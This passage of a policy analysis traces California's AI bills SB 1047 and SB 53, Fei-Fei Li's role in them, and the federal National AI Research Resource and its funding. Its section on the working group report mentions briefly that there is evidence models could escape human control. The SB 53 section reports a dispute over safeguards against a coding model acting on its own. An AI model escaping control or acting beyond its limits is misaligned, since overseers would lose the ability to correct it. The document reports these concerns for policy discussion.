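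The July text did leave a gap here, which is the best support for Li's charge that the threshold was arbitrary. Compute gets cheaper, and the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. If the price of compute had fallen to a thirtieth, the same $1 million project would have made a private university such as Stanford a developer, subject to audits and required to make statements under penalty of perjury. (Public universities may have been outside the bill, which defined developers as people, companies and other "nongovernmental" bodies.) From 2027 the new state agency could also have lowered the threshold. The $10 million floor closed the gap. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, points out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the floor.

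### The replies to Li

Wiener mostly answered his critics as a group. He told Fortune (2024) in July that SB 1047 was "a light touch, basic safety bill", and said at the town hall that he was not trying to cover startups. The August amendments were a more useful response than these remarks because they addressed the cost of fine-tuning and the scope of the shutdown duty.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, replied to Li by name in the same magazine. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2024), he called the bill a bare minimum and said that leading companies had already promised the White House much of what it required. He argued that making those promises law would stop a careless company from gaining an advantage by breaking them. Like Li, he would have preferred a federal law, but he saw no prospect of a gridlocked Congress passing one.

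Bengio wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", but he praised a bill that relied on them to assess their own risks. The outside audits only partly resolve this conflict, because the auditor would have checked whether a company complied with the law, and the company would still have chosen its own tests. He was more persuasive on open models, citing one that people were using to generate child pornography against its developer's terms. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so any check has to happen before then. He also admitted that compliance would take real work for much more advanced open models.

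Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, went through Li's claims one at a time in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. His best point was that she said she favored regulation but offered no proposal for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks. Li had ended her article by inviting Wiener to work with her on a better law, but she didn't say what it would contain.

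### World Labs and its investors

Fortune disclosed beneath Bengio's article that Wiener's office had facilitated it. Li's article carried no note about World Labs, the startup she was running, or its investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was fighting the bill, was one of three that led the company's first $230 million of funding. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, four days before Li's article, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned of lost innovation and "arbitrary obstacles". Brice (2024) later called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade" in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

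The objection is that Li presented herself as a scientist defending universities and small developers while her backers had money at stake. Her article used the phrase "little tech", in quotation marks, which Andreessen Horowitz had been promoting that summer. This is evidence of shared talking points, but it doesn't show that the firm was involved in the article.

World Labs had little to fear from SB 1047, because a single covered training run would have cost more than 40% of the money it had raised. Li had also been putting present harms ahead of extreme ones since 2023. Her investors had more at stake because the bill could affect other companies they owned or hoped to fund, and readers should have known about her connection to them. She does not appear to have answered the objection in public.

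Her opinion was influential in the debate. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it "ill informed". Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li.

### The veto and the working group

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. Li's complaint was almost the opposite, that the threshold would catch too many developers.

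Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group of experts to recommend new safeguards. Fortune (2024), reporting on the veto, noted that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill. Her co-leads were Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads computing and data science at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations."

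### What the working group recommended

The three co-leads and about 20 other scholars, several of them from HAI, published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version that June. They took no position on any particular bill.

They argued that lawmakers should not wait for a harm to happen before acting, because experiments, simulations and the history of other technologies also count as evidence. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. They were unsure whether people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but thought that if they are, doing nothing would be very harmful. When revising the draft, the group added that there was now more evidence that models could help novices with weapons and could escape human control.

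The group's main remedy was for AI developers to disclose more about where their training data came from, how they test and secure their models, and what happens once people use them. It cited the example of tobacco companies, which knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and hid this from the public.

The group also recommended testing by outsiders, because disclosure alone leaves the public relying on the company's word. Researchers who probe a model for flaws can lose their accounts or face legal threats for breaking the company's terms of use. The group proposed a "safe harbor" that would legally protect people who do this research in good faith, like the protection many companies offer to people who look for security holes in software.

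The group observed that a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, and suggested that whistleblower protections might cover good-faith reports of such conduct. It also proposed a system for reporting incidents, modeled partly on those in aviation and medicine. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The government would start with a narrow list of incidents to be reported and share what it learned with the responsible agencies.

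The group was wary of relying on one number to decide which developers a law covers. It thought a company's size was generally a poor guide, since a small firm can build a powerful model. Training compute is easy to measure before release and works as a first filter, but it doesn't measure what a model can do or how many people use it. The group advised combining compute with other measures for most purposes.

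### Did Li change her position?

There is a good case that Li changed her position. In February 2025 she had told governments to base policy on what AI can do now, and a month later she put her name to a draft report recommending that they prepare for harms nobody had yet seen. The final report also had a lot in common with SB 1047, the bill she had opposed. The bill contained whistleblower protections, incident reports and outside checks, none of which she had mentioned in her article.

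The other reading is that Li got the kind of policy she had asked for. In her article, she attacked liability, the shutdown duty, the threshold and the effect on academic research. The working group proposed neither a shutdown duty nor a ban on releasing risky models, and a safe harbor would help the academics she was worried about. Predicting harm from experiments also fits her slogan of "science, not science fiction" if the experiments are sound.

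The second reading explains the choice of tools well, but not the passage about extreme risks, which is hard to reconcile with Li's remark in May 2024 that extinction was overhyped. But a large group produced the report, and nobody outside it knows who wrote or insisted on which sentence. In later interviews, Li still treated talk of the end of humanity as hyperbole. The report therefore shows that she was willing to endorse more precaution alongside colleagues than she has argued for by herself.

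### SB 53

Wiener began 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, that protected whistleblowers and revived the public computing cluster. After the report came out, he added transparency rules, and his office said the amended bill would put the working group's recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also traced the bill back to the working group and the veto that preceded it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

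SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation for reporting serious dangers. The large companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation on the cheapest model it covered.

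The law leaves out several of the group's ideas. It has no safe harbor for outside researchers and doesn't require developers to disclose their training data. An earlier version would have made large developers hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The revenue condition also departs from the group's advice about company size. It spares startups and universities, which Li was concerned about in 2024, but a small company with a very dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties.

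Li, Chayes and Cuéllar welcomed the law in a joint statement that Newsom's office released when he signed it. They said it moved California toward the "trust but verify" principles in their report. That is milder than a full endorsement, and Li does not seem to have published a separate view of the law.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The watchdog said OpenAI's published plan therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods. Under SB 53 a company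 can be penalized for breaking its plan, but it writes the plan itself, and no independent auditor has to check whether it followed it.

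## The National AI Research Resource: what Etchemendy and Li asked for and what exists

Li and Etchemendy were asking the federal government to pay for computers for university research years before Li warned that SB 1047 would hurt such research. Their campaign helped create the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that gives American researchers access to compute, data and software. It has supported hundreds of projects, but with far less money than they wanted.

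### The proposal for a research cloud

Li and Etchemendy called for a "National Research Cloud" in part of one sentence of Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI*, published on 22 October 2019. They described the country's lack of preparation for AI as "a national emergency in the making" and proposed spending at least $120 billion over ten years, with $7 billion a year for research, $3 billion for education and $2 billion for startups.

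Etchemendy and Li made a separate proposal for the resource on 28 March 2020. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020) asked for a task force from government, universities and industry to set it up. HAI had organized the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter in support, but held the letter back while the university leaders dealt with the pandemic.

The argument has four steps:

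1. Leading AI research needs a great deal of compute and data.
2. A few companies control most of the compute and much of the data.
3. Universities therefore lose people to those companies, and research that serves the public but makes no profit suffers.
4. The government should therefore pay for compute and data that researchers everywhere can share.

The first step of the argument has become easier to defend since 2020, when Li and Etchemendy's example was Meena, a Google chatbot that took nearly $1.5 million of computing to train. By 2023 Google was spending almost $200 million on computing for one model, Gemini Ultra, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), which Li co-wrote. That is about 130 times as much. Still, some important AI research is cheap. FlashAttention, a faster way to run a key step in language models, came largely from Stanford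 researchers with far smaller budgets than Google's. The argument's first step holds for building the largest models and for studying behavior that appears only at that size.

Good evidence supports the second step too. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that companies made more than 90% of the notable models tracked for 2025 by HAI's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. But the government holds valuable data. Li and Etchemendy wanted it to open Medicare and veterans' health records to researchers, with privacy protections, and to release weather data that could help predict storms and crop yields.

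Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* (2023) covers an HAI event on 31 October 2023 where Etchemendy said the shortage of computing power "leaves the frontiers of AI exclusively in the hands of the most resourced", mainly industry, and could drain universities of talent. Fewer than 40% of new AI PhDs were then going into academia, and 1% into government. Li told the same audience that she knew of no university with more than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while training ChatGPT took tens of thousands.

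Computing is only one reason researchers leave universities, though. In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning mention reports that Meta offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more. Free GPUs will not match such offers, but they might keep someone who would accept a professor's salary if the university provided enough computing. Li said she had seen researchers leave because they lacked it.

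Etchemendy's best argument for the last step is about fairness. He told Axios on 1 April 2020 (*Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*) that a researcher at a Kansas college, for example, had "no way" to do such work. Stanford could hope to raise $1 billion for HAI from donors, but a small Kansas college can't, however good its researchers are, so a shared federal resource would make more difference there than at Stanford.

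### The task force's plan

Congress ordered the task force in a law that passed as part of the annual defense bill and took effect on 1 January 2021. Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director, had helped get the proposal into the legislation, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud*. That June, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, appointed 12 members, including Li but not Etchemendy.

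While the task force was working, Stanford HAI published *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a blueprint for the cloud by Stanford colleagues including the law professor Daniel Ho, the privacy researcher Jennifer King and Wald. Ho said they saw a need to shift AI research back toward long-term, non-commercial work.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force delivered its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The report proposed that one federal agency house the NAIRR and a committee of agencies set its direction. An independent organization would run it from day to day, but would not operate all the computers itself. Universities, government laboratories and companies would supply computing as a service, and federal agencies would choose these suppliers through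 funding competitions.

Researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses could use the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). For example, a team at a small university that wanted to train a model to spot early signs of kidney disease would apply through a single website for computing time, data and help from support staff. If the team needed only public data, it would work in an open zone with a simple login. Patient records would stay in a secure zone with stricter controls and computers close to the data. The organization running the NAIRR would work with an ethics board on rules for screening projects.

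The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for the computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million, so that new machines would arrive every two years. The organization running the program would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators would get $5 million.

### How far $433 million a year goes

Spread evenly, the task force's requested budget comes to about $433 million a year. Li, who served on the task force, had estimated in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI* that the cloud would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years, so the request was less than half of her minimum. Companies spend far more. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported that October.

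| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Li and Etchemendy's whole AI plan of 2019 | $12 billion |
| Li's range for the research cloud | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| The task force's plan for the NAIRR | $433 million |
| Amazon's capital spending in 2026 | $220 billion |

The task force's yearly budget is about 0.2% of Amazon's figure, or what Amazon spends in 17 hours. Amazon's total includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but if only half of it went to AI, the share would still be only 0.4%.

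The $375 million a year budgeted for resources could support a lot of research if the NAIRR spread it widely. It would cover 375 projects the size of the $1 million medical one in the SB 1047 example, or 3,750 at $100,000 each. Researchers could adapt open models to medicine or climate science, test them for bias and security flaws, and study how they work inside. Some projects need only a few more disks. Li told the 2023 event that her team, which was using cameras to monitor patients in intensive care, had run out of storage and had to delete video, so they chose the stretches when patients had left the room.

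The same money would not let universities keep up with companies in building frontier models. Each year it would pay for one training run on the scale of Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, but not quite a second, with nothing left for anyone else.

This limits one of the directors' arguments. Li and Etchemendy wrote in a Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why the US Needs a Moonshot Mentality for AI* (2023), that public-sector researchers urgently needed to "replicate and examine" the inner workings of AI models. A university with NAIRR time can examine an open model but can't replicate the largest ones at this price. However much computing time it has, it needs a company's permission to look inside a closed model.

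### What the pilot has delivered

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required a pilot, which began the following January. The first 35 projects all ran on government-funded computers, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NSF-funded systems hosted 27 of them, and Department of Energy computers, including the Summit supercomputer, hosted the other eight.

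NSF reported that by September 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams, with help from 14 federal agencies and 28 outside partners. A year later, NSF put the total at more than 800 projects. That is quick growth, but a project can be very small. In July 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park donated a million hours on high-end Nvidia GPUs (Brooks, 2025). A thousand GPUs would use up those hours in six weeks. Split equally among 400 teams, the hours would give each team one GPU for about three and a half months, which is useful for a PhD student but far too little to train a large language model.

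NSF does not appear to have published a figure for how much demand the pilot leaves unmet, so the number of projects isn't enough to tell whether the NAIRR is close to meeting researchers' needs.

NSF had planned to finish the pilot in January 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that NSF is now turning it into a lasting program within the agency. In September NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center with its counterpart in Texas. The center will manage the NAIRR's website and coordinate the institutions that supply computing. Its budget of $7 million a year is roughly an eighth of the task force's minimum estimate for the operating organization. The two budgets may not cover the same work, but the gap is large enough to suggest a leaner program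 than the task force planned.

In August, NSF announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional AI computing hubs. California, which is planning its own public computing cluster, might want a hub.

### Does the NAIRR help the big cloud companies?

In October 2021, two research institutes that study technology's effects on society, AI Now and Data & Society, sent the task force a joint objection. They argued that the NAIRR would probably rent its computing from the same few companies whose dominance had created the problem. Public money would then go to those companies, and academics would depend on them even more. The institutes doubted that wider access to this kind of computing would make AI more democratic, and urged the task force to consider other ways of spending the money.

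They had reason to be suspicious. Amazon's cloud business and Google backed the 2020 bill to create the task force, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020), and The Washington Times (2020) reported that IBM and Microsoft also supported the cloud. Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, later sat on the task force with Li, a former chief scientist there.

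The Stanford blueprint proposed using both commercial and public machines, which Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021) calls a "dual investment strategy". The government would start by negotiating discounted time on commercial clouds, because researchers could use them at once. Meanwhile, it would test publicly owned machines, which a national laboratory or university might run. The blueprint's cost comparison favored public ownership in the long run, because if researchers keep a supercomputer busy all the time, renting the same capacity from a cloud company costs several times as much as owning it.

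The temporary half of this plan risks becoming permanent. Researchers write their software for whatever system they have, and after five years on Amazon's cloud they will not want to move. The pilot has mostly avoided this so far by starting on public machines. Companies have mostly donated computing and software, so the government has not had to pay them much.

Donations also create dependence, because the donor decides what to give and when to stop. Klosowski similarly argues that a university that lent out its spare computing time would have no reason to continue if it paid for the electricity and staff but got little back. Companies do benefit, because students who learn on their products may later buy them. AMD, Li's employer since November 2026, was among the pilot's first contributors.

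The claim that public money would strengthen the cloud companies is weaker than the claim about dependence. Amazon's cloud business took in more than $100 billion in 2024. If it had received the task force's entire $375 million a year for resources, that would have added about a third of one percent to its revenue. But these figures also support the institutes' wider complaint, because a program this small can't do much about the concentration of compute. Helping researchers work despite that concentration is useful, but Li and Etchemendy's language about democratizing AI implied a larger effect.

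### The CREATE AI Act

NSF could shrink or end the NAIRR as easily as it extended it, because no law requires the program to exist. The CREATE AI Act would require it. Members of both parties introduced the bill in both chambers in July 2023, and Li and Etchemendy urged Congress to pass it in their Wall Street Journal article that December. According to Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024), it was still waiting for a vote in November 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and supporters then had to introduce it again.

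The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the current text, would require NSF to set up the NAIRR if NSF's director finds that the pilot was successful. That condition probably doesn't give NSF much room to avoid setting it up, since NSF was already calling the pilot successful in September 2025. NSF also planned a formal evaluation for the 2026 budget year, which could give the director a firmer basis for the finding.

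The bill would open the NAIRR to people at American universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and government-funded research centers. Small businesses would qualify only if they had received federal funding, a narrower rule than the task force proposed. NSF could charge for use beyond a free tier. The NAIRR's operator would have to publish a yearly review of its performance. The pilot relies on donated resources, and the bill would require NSF to seek partnerships with universities, companies and nonprofits that can donate them.

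The bill contains no dollar amount, so the free tier would depend on what Congress provided each year. Congress could pass the bill and then provide very little. The lack of a set amount may have made the bill easier to support. The committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026.

Neither the full House nor the Senate appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026. Unless both pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse again. The NAIRR would survive, as it did in January 2025 when President Trump revoked the order that had created the pilot. But a university deciding whether to build a research program around the NAIRR would still have no assurance that it will exist in five years.

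### Asking for laboratories as well as computers

In late 2025 the White House science office asked how the government could speed up American science. Etchemendy and Li replied on 26 December with six colleagues, including Landay, Ho and Wald. In Stanford HAI's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), they again asked the government to put the NAIRR into law and fund it fully, though this time they called it only "an essential first step".

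Etchemendy and Li mainly asked for "team science", in which computer scientists, software engineers and specialists in a field such as biology work together in dedicated laboratories. Universities, government and companies would run these laboratories jointly, sharing data, computing and AI models built for the purpose. They would resemble the national laboratories, such as the particle accelerator center at Stanford. Etchemendy and Li also wanted the government to require that software and datasets from the AI work it funds be openly available.

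The request suits a budget of a few hundred million dollars a year better than the 2020 proposal did. Divided among hundreds of projects, that money will never produce a large model, but a laboratory that concentrated it on one or two might build something useful and let everyone study it. The laboratory would also employ the engineers that universities lack. Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning had complained about that shortage two months earlier, and remote access to a computer does not fix it.

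But the researcher in Kansas whom Etchemendy spoke of in 2020 may not be near one of these laboratories. The signers propose to address this by having several connected centers and sharing the results openly. That would give her a finished model to work with, but less say in what the laboratory builds. Their plan also brings companies into the laboratories, although their letter warns against letting "commercial viability" steer research. Open publication would help protect against that if the government enforced it even when a partner wanted to keep a result private.

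Any money for this will have to come from a shrinking federal research budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told lawmakers that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). At the same time, the government was pledging $5 billion for AI in science. A chemist could therefore gain free computing time but lose the grant that pays the students who would use it.
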